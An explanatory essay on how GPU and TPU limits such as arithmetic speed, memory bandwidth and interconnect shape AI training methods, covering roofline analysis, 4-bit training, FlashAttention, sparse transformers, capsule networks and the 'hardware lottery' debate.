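# How hardware constraints shape AI training methods and research directions

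## What limits a training run

Companies train large AI models on accelerators, chips that do many simple arithmetic operations at the same time. The two best-known kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), which mostly come from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Accelerators do some kinds of calculation much more efficiently than others, and good ones are expensive and sometimes hard to buy. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to work on methods that suit the chips they have, regardless of the merits of the alternatives. This also matters for AI safety, because some techniques for understanding or controlling a model need more computing resources ("compute") than ordinary training does, or different kinds of resources.

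### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long chain of calculations with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of text layer by layer and predicts a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A formula turns the error of that prediction into a single number, the loss. The backward pass works back through the layers and computes how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. These values are the gradients. Finally, a procedure called the optimiser shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

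Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which multiplies one grid of numbers by another. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists three such multiplications for an ordinary layer. One is in the forward pass, and two in the backward pass compute the gradients for the layer's inputs and its weights. Learning from a passage therefore takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as just running it through the network.

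A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies and the way they connect. A recurrent network goes through a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, which it updates at each token, so step 500 cannot begin before step 499 has finished. A transformer, the architecture behind almost all current chatbots, has no such summary. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query with the keys of the earlier tokens and mixes in their values according to how well each key matches, an operation called attention. During training the whole text already exists, so a transformer can process all the tokens at once. However, the work of attention grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrent network's work grows only in proportion to the length.

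*How to Scale Your Model* (2025), an online textbook by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, says that the field had a variety of architectures five years earlier, but that now "we mostly just have the Transformer". The exceptions include hybrid models. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), for example, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues trained an Nvidia model with 24 layers of Mamba-2, a modern relative of the recurrent network, and only 4 layers of attention.

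### The four limits of a chip

*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes the TPU as a matrix multiplication core attached to a stack of fast memory, a description that also roughly fits a modern GPU. Four quantities limit what such a chip can do. The figures are for Nvidia's H100, which has been widely used in recent years.

| Limit | What it measures | H100 |
|---|---|---|
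| Arithmetic speed | Operations per second | About 989 trillion, on 16-bit numbers |
| Memory capacity | Data the chip can hold | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | Data moved between memory and arithmetic units | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| Interconnect | Data moved between chips | 900 gigabytes per second, over Nvidia's own links |

Nvidia's specification sheet lists twice that arithmetic speed, but *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of the textbook, notes that the higher figure holds only when the data contain zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. The lower figure is also a maximum, and H100s usually reach 80 to 85% of it, according to the chapter.

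Memory capacity, unlike the other three limits, determines whether a job fits on the hardware at all. Training needs room for the weights, the values the optimiser keeps for each weight, and the intermediate results of the forward pass (activations), which the backward pass reuses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *All About Transformer Inference*, also from the textbook, estimates 40 gigabytes for the weights, 100 for the optimiser and about 2,500 for activations. Together these would fill the memory of 33 H100s. After training, the same model needs 26 gigabytes for its weights.

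Memory bandwidth is the least intuitive of the limits. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, enough time for its arithmetic units to perform about 24 trillion operations. If a method does little with each byte it fetches, those units sit idle, so the number of operations per byte, or arithmetic intensity, largely determines how fast the method runs. The imbalance has been growing. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. The 80-fold figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, but arithmetic in shorter formats has sped up even more. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, also conclude that data movement increasingly determines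 efficiency.

Interconnect can limit training speed as soon as a model occupies more than one chip, because the chips must exchange partial results during every pass. The links between servers are much slower than those inside one, so training speed also depends on which chips have to exchange data.

### Fewer bits per number

Engineers can ease all four limits at once by writing each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 lets the same memory hold twice as many numbers and the same links carry twice as many per second. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are also smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. The H100 does 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed, and Nvidia's later Blackwell generation does 4-bit arithmetic at four or six times its 16-bit speed, depending on the version.

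Four-bit numbers reduce precision. In Nvidia's format, each number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each block of sixteen numbers shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks the block to fit this range. Scaled values that fall between the available ones are rounded, and the rounding errors can build up over a long run.

The problem looks manageable with 8 bits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25% compared with 16 bits, in trials on earlier models. Nvidia's researchers described 8-bit training as widely adopted by September 2025.

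The case for 4 bits is less settled. The same Nvidia team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 4 bits and compared it with the same model trained in 8 bits. The gap in loss stayed within 1% for most of the run and grew to slightly over 1.5% by the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on a broad knowledge test, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model, but about three points lower on coding. Agrusa and colleagues later combined the best features of several recipes and, after a trillion tokens each, finished within 1.2% of 16-bit loss on an 8-billion-parameter model and within 0.81% on a 30-billion-parameter one. Both teams had to keep roughly the last 15% of the network in 16 bits. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the smaller model into 4 bits, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens.

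4-bit training uses 4-bit numbers for only part of the work. Nvidia's recipe keeps attention in longer formats and stores the master copy of the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's records in 32 bits. The method mainly speeds up the big matrix multiplications, and it reduces memory use by much less than you would expect from the bit count.

Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their training recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at the start. This matters for testing any new training method, because a short, inexpensive trial could reveal a disastrous recipe but not identify the best one.

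### Which limit comes first

Language model training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token across a huge collection of text. Because batches are large and the text is known in advance, the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. Arithmetic speed therefore tends to be the first limit on pretraining, provided that engineers have spread the model over enough chips to hold it and the links between those chips are fast enough.

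In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring program or a second model grades them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Even a transformer has to generate these answers one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The system stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Each step reads the weights and the cache from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them. *SortedRL* (2026) therefore identifies memory bandwidth as the main constraint on this phase.

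In reinforcement learning, generating answers takes up most of the training time. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 Nvidia GPUs. Generating answers took 134 seconds of a 185-second training step, and updating the model's weights took 31. In a second set-up, generation took 100 of 151 seconds. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Buyya and colleagues (2026) collect other measurements, in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long answers, over 90% of the time.

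Generating many answers in parallel can ease the bandwidth bottleneck, because the chip can use each reading of the weights for all of them. But each answer needs its own cache. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that as batches grow, either arithmetic or cache traffic eventually becomes the bottleneck, while memory capacity limits the batch size. Memory is already tight during reinforcement learning because the weights, gradients, optimiser records and cache all share it, as *NgramRL* (2026) observes.

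Once people are using the model, its weights no longer change. The chip processes a user's prompt in one go, much as in pretraining, and is usually limited by arithmetic. It then writes the reply token by token and is limited by bandwidth. Long conversations also strain memory capacity. For Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model whose design did little to shrink the cache, 8,192 tokens take up 6.7 gigabytes, so four conversations of that length need more memory than the model's weights. According to Ma and Patterson, chipmakers have historically made hardware for this stage by scaling down training systems.

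### Three meanings of "hardware constraint"

"Hardware constraints" can refer to what a chip does well, what it costs, or whether a buyer can get it. DeepSeek ran into all three, and its engineers wrote about them unusually openly.

A chip's design determines which operations it does efficiently. Zhao and colleagues invented an 8-bit number format, based on logarithms, that gave better training accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters. They did not adopt it because their GPUs had no circuits for it, and converting numbers back and forth as they passed between chips could add an overhead of 50 to 100%. A larger budget would not have helped unless they had commissioned a new chip.

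Unlike the other limits, cost depends on who is paying. Zhao and colleagues describe the largest companies' clusters, which have tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, as a serious barrier for smaller teams. Not all components get cheaper over time, either. According to Ma and Patterson, the price per gigabyte of the stacked memory used in accelerators rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary server memory had roughly halved since 2022.

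Limited supply can constrain even a buyer with money. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules, with link bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek's network design could support up to 16,384 GPUs, but the company deployed just over two thousand because of policy and regulation. In 2026, a surge in demand has raised prices for all kinds of memory. The three meanings overlap in practice. For example, the H800's links were slow because of export rules, but DeepSeek's engineers had to work with them as part of the chip's design.

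### The thesis in four claims

The argument that hardware steers AI research, and that safety pays part of the price, breaks down into four claims.

1. Hardware favours some methods. Two methods with equal promise can differ greatly in how much of a chip's speed they can use, and the faster one gets bigger and better-funded trials. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, coined the term "hardware lottery" for ideas that win in this way.
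2. Investment reinforces the favoured methods. Programmers write fast code for whatever is already popular. Chip designers, who according to *How to Scale Your Model* often have to bet on algorithms two to three years ahead, have good reason to bet on it too.
3. Scarcity decides which alternatives anyone tries. If only a long run can show whether a method works, the people who control the chips also control which methods get a fair test.
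4. Safety techniques with other compute needs lose out. A technique that calls for extra memory, unusual operations or a separate large run would then receive less effort than its expected benefit per unit of cost would justify.

A reader could accept the first two claims and still reject the fourth, so each needs its own evidence. *How to Scale Your Model* offers some support for the first two. It says that promising architectures routinely fail because they run inefficiently at scale or because nobody does the work to make them efficient. However, this is the testimony of experienced engineers, not a count of cases. Another possible explanation is that the transformer and the methods around it won because they learn better, and chips were then designed to suit them.

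## Why equal amounts of arithmetic take unequal time

Two methods can require the same number of operations but take very different amounts of time on the same chip, mostly because of data movement. Engineers estimate the difference with the roofline model, which uses only three numbers: the chip's peak arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth, and the method's arithmetic intensity, or operations per byte of data moved.

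### The roofline model

A chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. This gives a simple formula:

> attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph, attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the flat "roof" of peak speed. It reaches the roof where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth, a ratio that the Nvidia-hosted slides *Performance Analysis of GPU-Accelerated Applications Using the Roofline Model* call the "machine balance". For the H100, this is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. Faster arithmetic units won't speed up a method whose intensity is below this ratio.

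Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* shows how to calculate the intensity of a matrix product. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK operations, half multiplications and half additions. With 16-bit numbers, reading both inputs and writing the result moves 2(MK + KN + MN) bytes. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the intensity is 4,096 ÷ 3, or about 1,365 operations per byte, so the H100 can in principle run at full speed. Replacing the second matrix with a vector lowers the intensity to about 1 and the H100's speed to about 0.3% of its peak, because the chip reads every entry of the first matrix and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition.

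Multiplying the two large matrices takes 137 billion operations, which the H100 could do in about 0.14 milliseconds. It could also multiply the first matrix by each column of the second in turn. The arithmetic is identical, but this takes about 41 milliseconds if the chip fetches the first matrix from main memory each time. Handling roughly 345 columns at once would reach the break-even point, which is why large batches are useful.

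The smaller operations between matrix products also take up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. In Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has an intensity of 315 at a batch size of 512. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, has an intensity of 0.25 at any batch size.

The break-even point differs between generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia lists the specifications of Rubin, its 2026 GPU, without the benefit of skipped zeros:

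| Chip and number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Break-even intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 2.04 | 153 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 19.2 | 1,823 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the break-even point is lower on Rubin than on the H100 because bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic speed. Most of Rubin's extra speed is in shorter formats, so a method that needs 16-bit precision gives up almost nine-tenths of the chip's peak speed. A method that works in 4 bits also moves fewer bytes. With 4-bit inputs and a 16-bit result, our large matrix product reaches an intensity of about 2,730, which is 1.5 times the break-even point, compared with 4.6 times on the H100.

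The roofline is an upper limit, and real programs can fall well below it. The H100 reaches 989 trillion operations per second only in its Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices. Other arithmetic runs on general-purpose cores, for which Nvidia lists 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Awkward matrix sizes can also waste time. A GPU divides a large result matrix into tiles and spreads them over its processors. The A100 has 108 processors, and in one of Nvidia's examples, a result with 1,536 columns makes exactly 108 tiles. Adding eight columns creates nine more tiles, which need a second round, so the calculation takes about twice as long.

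Software also adds delays. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, a guide for programmers, divides running time into arithmetic, memory traffic and overhead, meaning everything else. *The Framework Tax* (2023) found that language models designed to use fewer operations often did not run correspondingly faster. It attributes most of this gap to frameworks, the software libraries researchers use to build models, and finds that the gap grows as chips get faster.

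### Parallel and sequential training

A classical recurrent network updates its running summary, h, at each token, x:

> h(t) = f(W × h(t−1) + U × x(t))

W and U are weight matrices, and f is a nonlinear function that maps each number into a fixed range. Suppose a text has 4,096 tokens, and the summary and each token are lists of 4,096 numbers. The chip can calculate U × x for all the tokens in one large matrix product, because the whole text is available. But it can't calculate W × h(2) until it has finished h(2), which depends on h(1), and so on through the text, so it has to perform 4,096 matrix-vector products one after another. It can't multiply the W's together in advance, because f is applied between them.

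A transformer layer processes the same text as follows:

1. It stacks the tokens into a matrix with 4,096 rows.
2. It multiplies this matrix by three weight matrices, which produces every token's query, key and value at once.
3. It multiplies all the queries by all the keys, which gives a table of scores for every pair of tokens.
4. It blanks out the scores for later tokens, so that the model can't look ahead at the answer, and turns each row of remaining scores into proportions that add up to one.
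5. It multiplies the table by the values, then multiplies the result by a fourth weight matrix.

In a transformer, computing one token's result in a layer doesn't require any other token's result from that layer. Only the layers have to run in order, so a 32-layer transformer runs 32 layers in sequence regardless of the text's length, while a recurrent network needs at least 4,096 steps for a 4,096-token text.

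In this example, the transformer's attention layer does about 825 billion operations, three times as many as the recurrent layer, which does about 275 billion. At full speed on an H100, the attention layer would take about 0.8 milliseconds. The recurrent layer would take about 41 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent reading W repeatedly.

Engineers can narrow this gap by processing hundreds of texts side by side, because the chip can then use each reading of W for all of them. They can also try to keep W in the small on-chip memory. However, the steps still have to happen in order, and each one has to contain enough work to occupy the whole chip. Nvidia's performance guide gives an extreme example of too little parallel work, in which a single thread fetches 16 bytes and performs 16,000 operations on them. This work has an intensity of 1,000 operations per byte, but nearly all of the chip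 sits idle.

The transformer loses this advantage when it generates an answer, because it then works token by token too. Some modern recurrent models, including the Mamba-2 layers in Nvidia's hybrid model, have update rules simple enough that a chip can regroup the calculations and do them in parallel.

### FlashAttention

For years, attention ran far below the chip's limits because of the table of scores. Each transformer layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, on shorter lists of numbers. For one head with 128 numbers per token and a text of 8,192 tokens, the queries, keys, values and results take up 8.4 megabytes in total, while the table has 67 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes.

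A straightforward program writes this table to memory, reads it back to turn the scores into proportions, writes the proportions, and reads them back to multiply them by the values. This moves about 545 megabytes for 34 billion operations, an intensity of 63 operations per byte. That would limit an H100 to about a fifth of its peak speed.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids writing the table to main memory. It loads blocks of queries, keys and values into on-chip memory, calculates one tile of the table, uses it and discards it. Each proportion depends on the sum of its whole row, and the program has the complete sum only after processing the last tile, so FlashAttention keeps a running sum and rescales its partial result as each new tile comes in. The final result is the same as if the whole table had been stored, apart from rounding.

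If the chip moved only the 8.4 megabytes of inputs and results, the intensity would rise from 63 to about 4,096. Real programs read some of the data more than once, but they still avoid most of the traffic. During training, FlashAttention recalculates the tiles in the backward pass instead of storing them, so it does more arithmetic than the straightforward program but still finishes much sooner.

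Chip designers have since worked on the next bottleneck, which is calculating the exponentials that turn attention scores into proportions. Tensor Cores don't calculate exponentials. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*, Rubin calculates 16-bit exponentials four times as fast as Blackwell, so that attention keeps up with the faster matrix multiplications.

### Why skipping zeros can take longer

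Transformers waste a lot of work multiplying by zero in their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* that these layers hold over two-thirds of a model's parameters and, in larger models, account for over 80% of its arithmetic. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each feed-forward layer were active for any given token. A mild penalty on activity during training reduced that average to fewer than 30.

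Programs that skip the zeros can run slower than programs that multiply everything. If the non-zeros are in unpredictable places ("unstructured sparsity"), the program has to record where each one belongs and fetch the matching weights from scattered parts of memory. The remaining numbers also don't form the solid blocks that Tensor Cores multiply. A program running on the H100's general-purpose cores, which have about a fifteenth of the Tensor Cores' peak speed, would have to skip about 93% of the arithmetic to break even, before counting the extra bookkeeping.

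Fixed patterns avoid most of these problems. The H100 has circuits for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The chip stores the other two with a short code for their positions, so every group takes the same space and the same time. According to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a cloud company's guide, this pattern accounts for the doubled speed on Nvidia's specification sheet. But an engineer has to remove two numbers from each group even if three of them matter, and a matrix that is 99% zeros gains no more than one that is half zeros. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, skip whole matrices and leave the rest dense.

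Scattered zeros are more useful when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. When a model writes a reply for a single user, the chip can skip reading the weights attached to any neuron whose value is zero. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* reports that setting half of the values to zero made text generation up to 1.8 times as fast, close to the theoretical maximum of 2. The benefit is harder to get with a large batch, because different tokens need different weights, so the chip reads most of them anyway.

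Cetin and colleagues at Nvidia and Sakana AI worked on large batches, where ordinary dense programs perform best. An older storage format, ELLPACK, moves the non-zeros in each row to the front and records their original columns. This requires the complete row, but fast matrix programs calculate their results in separate tiles, so packing takes another pass through memory.

Their format, TwELL (short for tile-wise ELLPACK), packs each tile separately. The kernel, or low-level program, that calculates a tile also packs it before writing it to memory. A second kernel then does the rest of the layer's work for the active neurons only. Training needed a further change because some tokens activate more than ten times as many neurons as the average token. The team stored the rows for the few tokens with many active neurons in full so the Tensor Cores could process them, and stored the other rows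 in compact form.

They compared sparse and ordinary models of four sizes on H100s:

| Parameters | Change in speed when running | Change in speed when training | Average test accuracy, ordinary and sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +17.0% | −1.5% | 40.4% and 40.4% |
| 1 billion | +18.1% | +7.1% | 44.6% and 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | +18.8% | +11.6% | 46.4% and 46.2% |
| 2 billion | +20.5% | +21.9% | 49.1% and 48.8% |

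A gain of about 20% is modest for layers with more than 99% zeros, partly because the chip must still compute one of the layer's three matrix products in full to find which neurons are active, and attention takes as long as before. If feed-forward layers made up 80% of the arithmetic, skipping the other two products would cut the total by about half and could double the speed, far more than the measured gain. Part of the training gain for the largest model also came from a larger batch on each chip.

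These results show that scattered zeros can save time on current GPUs, but the largest model tested had only 2 billion parameters and trained on 40 billion tokens. The effect on quality also needs testing at larger scale. Cetin and colleagues call a loss increase of up to 2% negligible, although the 4-bit training teams worked hard to reduce gaps of 1 to 1.5%. Cetin and colleagues study zeros in the activations, but researchers who put zeros in the weights to make models easier to interpret face a similar mismatch with the hardware.

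### Capsule networks

An operation that few people use is even harder to run fast. Barham and Isard ran into this problem while working on capsule networks, an architecture for recognising images. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they argue that accelerators and their software had made unusual research ideas harder to explore.

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) instead uses capsules, which are groups of neurons. Each capsule outputs a number indicating whether some object is present and a 4 × 4 matrix for the object's pose (its position and orientation relative to the viewer). For example, a capsule for a nose multiplies the nose's pose by a learned matrix to predict the pose of the face. When the predictions from several parts agree, the network has evidence for a face.

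Image networks normally use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture and multiply numbers one by one. Capsules replace these single numbers with small matrices, so the program must loop over several more dimensions. Barham and Isard found that this ran reasonably efficiently on ordinary processors (CPUs), which handle arbitrary loops well. On an accelerator, the program must also divide the work among thousands of threads and decide what to keep in on-chip memory. These choices matter a great deal for capsules because a single product of two 4 × 4 matrices has an intensity of only about 1.3, so to run fast, the program must reuse the same poses and learned matrices many times before discarding them.

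Accelerator software handles this complexity with a small set of carefully tuned kernels for popular operations, but it had none for capsules. Compilers that generate kernels automatically were not good enough to fill the gap. In a test on an ordinary convolution, the generated kernel was still eight times slower after an hour's search. One compiler did beat hand-written GPU code after about 17 minutes, but only for a single kernel, and a full model can contain many.

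The easiest and fastest way to implement capsules was to build them from operations that the two main frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, already supported. This meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as necessary, so the arithmetic intensity, as defined in the roofline model, was about a hundredth of what it could have been.

Barham and Isard also describe how the reliance on fixed kernels sustains itself. For example, researchers might like to label the dimensions of their data by name ("height", "colour") instead of remembering their order, but few experiment with this because the kernels require a fixed order. Kernel engineers, in turn, have little reason to support other arrangements while nobody's code uses them. Even a fast new kernel may need its data in a different layout from the kernels around it, and the program then spends time converting between the two.

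This is good evidence that an unusual operation can be slow for reasons unrelated to how well it learns, but much weaker evidence that capsules would otherwise have succeeded. *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) disputes one of the main advantages claimed for them and notes that such claims lack thorough comparisons. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) attributes their failure to scale to the networks themselves. Slow software probably made these weaknesses harder to find, but it didn't cause them.

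### What hardware fit depends on

Hardware fit, the share of a chip's peak speed that a method can use, depends on the method, its software and the chip together, so the fit of transformers or capsules on GPUs can change. FlashAttention improved the fit of attention on existing chips by changing only the program. Cetin and colleagues changed both the program and the model, because they needed a training penalty to get enough zeros. Rubin improves the fit of attention through a hardware change, computing exponentials faster.

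Better software cannot remove every limit on speed. No kernel can make a lone matrix-vector product run at full speed when the matrix has to come from main memory, or calculate a classical recurrent network's last step before its first. Getting past these limits requires changing the method or the chip. Better code might speed up a method that runs far below its roofline, but a method already close to a low roofline needs a different design.

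The distinction matters when a laboratory decides which ideas to pursue, because an early speed test measures the available software as well as the idea. But better software requires scarce expertise. Cetin and colleagues had Nvidia engineers on the team and still had to write special kernels for the H100. A small group with an unproven architecture would struggle to find that kind of help.

A method can run at a high share of the hardware's peak speed and still be inefficient. A dense program that multiplies mostly by zeros keeps the Tensor Cores busy, but nearly all of those multiplications are useless. TwELL finishes sooner even though it moves some of the work to slower cores. The time or money needed to reach a given quality is therefore a better guide for choosing between methods than the share of peak speed.

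## Whether winning ideas win on merit or on hardware fit

A method that gives better results per dollar than its rivals may learn better, or it may just make better use of the available chips. If the transformer learns better, the field lost little by dropping the alternatives, but if it mainly suits GPUs, some of them may deserve another trial on different hardware.

### A test for the hardware lottery

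Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the term for a research idea that wins because it suits "the available software and hardware", and not because it is superior to other directions. This leaves open what "superior" means for two ideas that need different machines. A stricter version is easier to test. Idea A wins by lottery over idea B if A does better on existing hardware, but B would do better if each ran on hardware suited to it. If Q is the quality a method reaches on a given chip with a given budget, both of these must hold:

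> Q(A, existing chip) > Q(B, existing chip)
>
> Q(B, chip suited to B) > Q(A, chip suited to A)

Suppose a million dollars of training on today's GPUs gives a loss of 2.0 with method A and 2.2 with method B, and B would reach 1.8 on a chip designed for it. That doesn't show that A won because of hardware fit, since A might reach 1.7 on a chip designed for it. In that case, B would do better on its own chip than on GPUs, but A would still win if each method had its own chip.

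The stricter version excludes some cases that Hooker's wording covers, such as when two ideas are equally good and one wins because it suits the hardware better. It also requires a fair comparison, in which both chips get similar design effort and manufacturing technology. The answer can also depend on the compute budget, because some methods look good in small runs but fall behind in large ones.

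Hooker's definition of the hardware lottery mentions software, but a software lottery is a separate problem. An idea loses a software lottery if it would beat the winning idea on the same chip, given equally good kernels and libraries. Programmers can fix that, while a next-generation chip, by Hooker's figures, typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to produce. Missing software held back capsule networks, at least partly, and may also hold back some alternatives to the GPU. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) names the maturity of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as the GPU's decisive advantage, and finds that GPUs keep their lead even over competing chips with equal or better specifications.

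An idea can also fail because of bad timing, when no affordable machine of any design can run it yet. This can happen even when no rival idea benefited from the hardware.

### Hooker's historical cases

Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer, the Analytical Engine, in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas, including memory and conditional branching, about a century later, when they could use vacuum tubes from radio and radar equipment. Hooker counts this as an early hardware lottery, but it looks more like bad timing. Babbage lacked suitable parts, but his design didn't lose to a worse programmable computer that suited the workshops of the day.

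Hooker's main example is how long neural networks took to gain acceptance. Researchers invented backpropagation, the procedure behind the backward pass, in 1963, reinvented it twice, and by 1989 had combined it with convolutional networks for images. By her count, wide acceptance took another three decades. She blames CPUs, which handled large matrix products badly because they pass data through a narrow channel to memory. Several groups built special chips for neural networks around 1990, but without a consumer market they couldn't afford to keep improving them. In the 2000s, researchers found that GPUs, developed for video games and film animation, worked well for neural networks.

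The contest between symbolic AI and neural networks comes closest to a fair test of merit, because both eventually ran on suitable hardware. Neural networks did better. Symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, dominated research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and Hooker lists several machines from that period whose designs favoured logic programming, including the Connection Machine of 1985. The gap in time weakens the comparison. A GPU from 2012 did far more arithmetic per dollar than any machine from 1985, and researchers had much more data by then. A neural network chip in 1985 might still have been too slow to produce impressive results, in which case neural networks were delayed mostly because they came too early.

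Hooker's most striking numbers come from image recognition. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to classify cats, and by her account another team solved the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The counts exaggerate the difference because each GPU contains many arithmetic units, and they don't measure training time or price. Both teams used neural networks, so the case shows how much hardware can change the computing resources an idea needs, not that a better idea lost. Google's result also shows that a company with enough money could make neural networks work on unsuitable machines.

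Hooker's last case is about programming languages. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to master Lisp or Prolog, which handled logical expressions well. Neural networks were cumbersome to write in either, so most neural network researchers used low-level languages such as C++ until better tools such as Matlab (1992) and Torch (2002) arrived. This is a plausible software lottery, but the influence probably ran both ways, because symbolic researchers had good reason to adopt languages that suited the work they already wanted to do. She claims only that the long popularity of symbolic AI was not independent of its tools.

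### The case for merit

The best-known argument on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search or learning.

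His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, using much more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and relied even less on human knowledge.

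On this view, the ability to use more computation is itself the merit. The transformer is the better method, and didn't win by luck, because it can keep thousands of chips in use and a classical recurrent network can't.

Sutton's argument is strong against hand-built knowledge, but it is less useful for comparing two methods that both learn from data, such as a transformer and a recurrent network. It also treats computation as a single resource, although the arithmetic speed of chips has grown much faster than their memory bandwidth. A method that needs lots of bandwidth could therefore gain much less from newer chips. Even in Sutton's chess example, the winning method used "special hardware and software", including a machine designed for it.

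Defenders of the merit view can also reply that chips followed successful models. Hooker partly agrees, writing that hardware is "catching up" with machine learning. She adds that chip designers concentrate on older models with proven commercial uses because a chip only pays off if it is used for more than three years. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, writes that chipmakers now prioritize AI over traditional scientific computing in their plans. Rubin's faster exponentials are a clear example of a chip feature that speeds up attention.

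However, this reply doesn't explain how the transformer won. GPUs predate modern neural networks by decades, and Google described its first TPU in 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Those chips suited matrix multiplication because earlier neural networks already needed it. The transformer then made better use of them than recurrent networks could. Other architectures have also had to run on chips that weren't designed for them. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) finds that image generators and the hardware they run on evolved independently, and that Nvidia did not design its A100 for diffusion models, which are now a standard kind of image generator.

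### Three kinds of comparison

The history is consistent with both views, so direct comparisons between architectures matter more. These comparisons differ in what they hold equal, and many measure arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

| Kept equal | What the result can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Which method learns more from the same amount of arithmetic | How long the arithmetic takes or what it costs |
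| Time or money on existing chips | Which method a laboratory should choose today | Whether the loser would win on other chips |
| Cost on purpose-built chips | Whether the winner won by lottery | Which method is the better choice on existing chips |

Only the last comparison applies the test directly, and researchers have almost never run it. An equal-FLOP comparison is the best substitute, because it removes the speed advantage that a method gets from current chips. It is still not completely neutral, because it counts every operation equally, and a chip designer could make some operations much faster than others.

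### Transformers against the older recurrent networks

The transformer's main predecessor in language modelling was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its running summary keeps and discards. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of parameters, trained on the same text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later ones less well.

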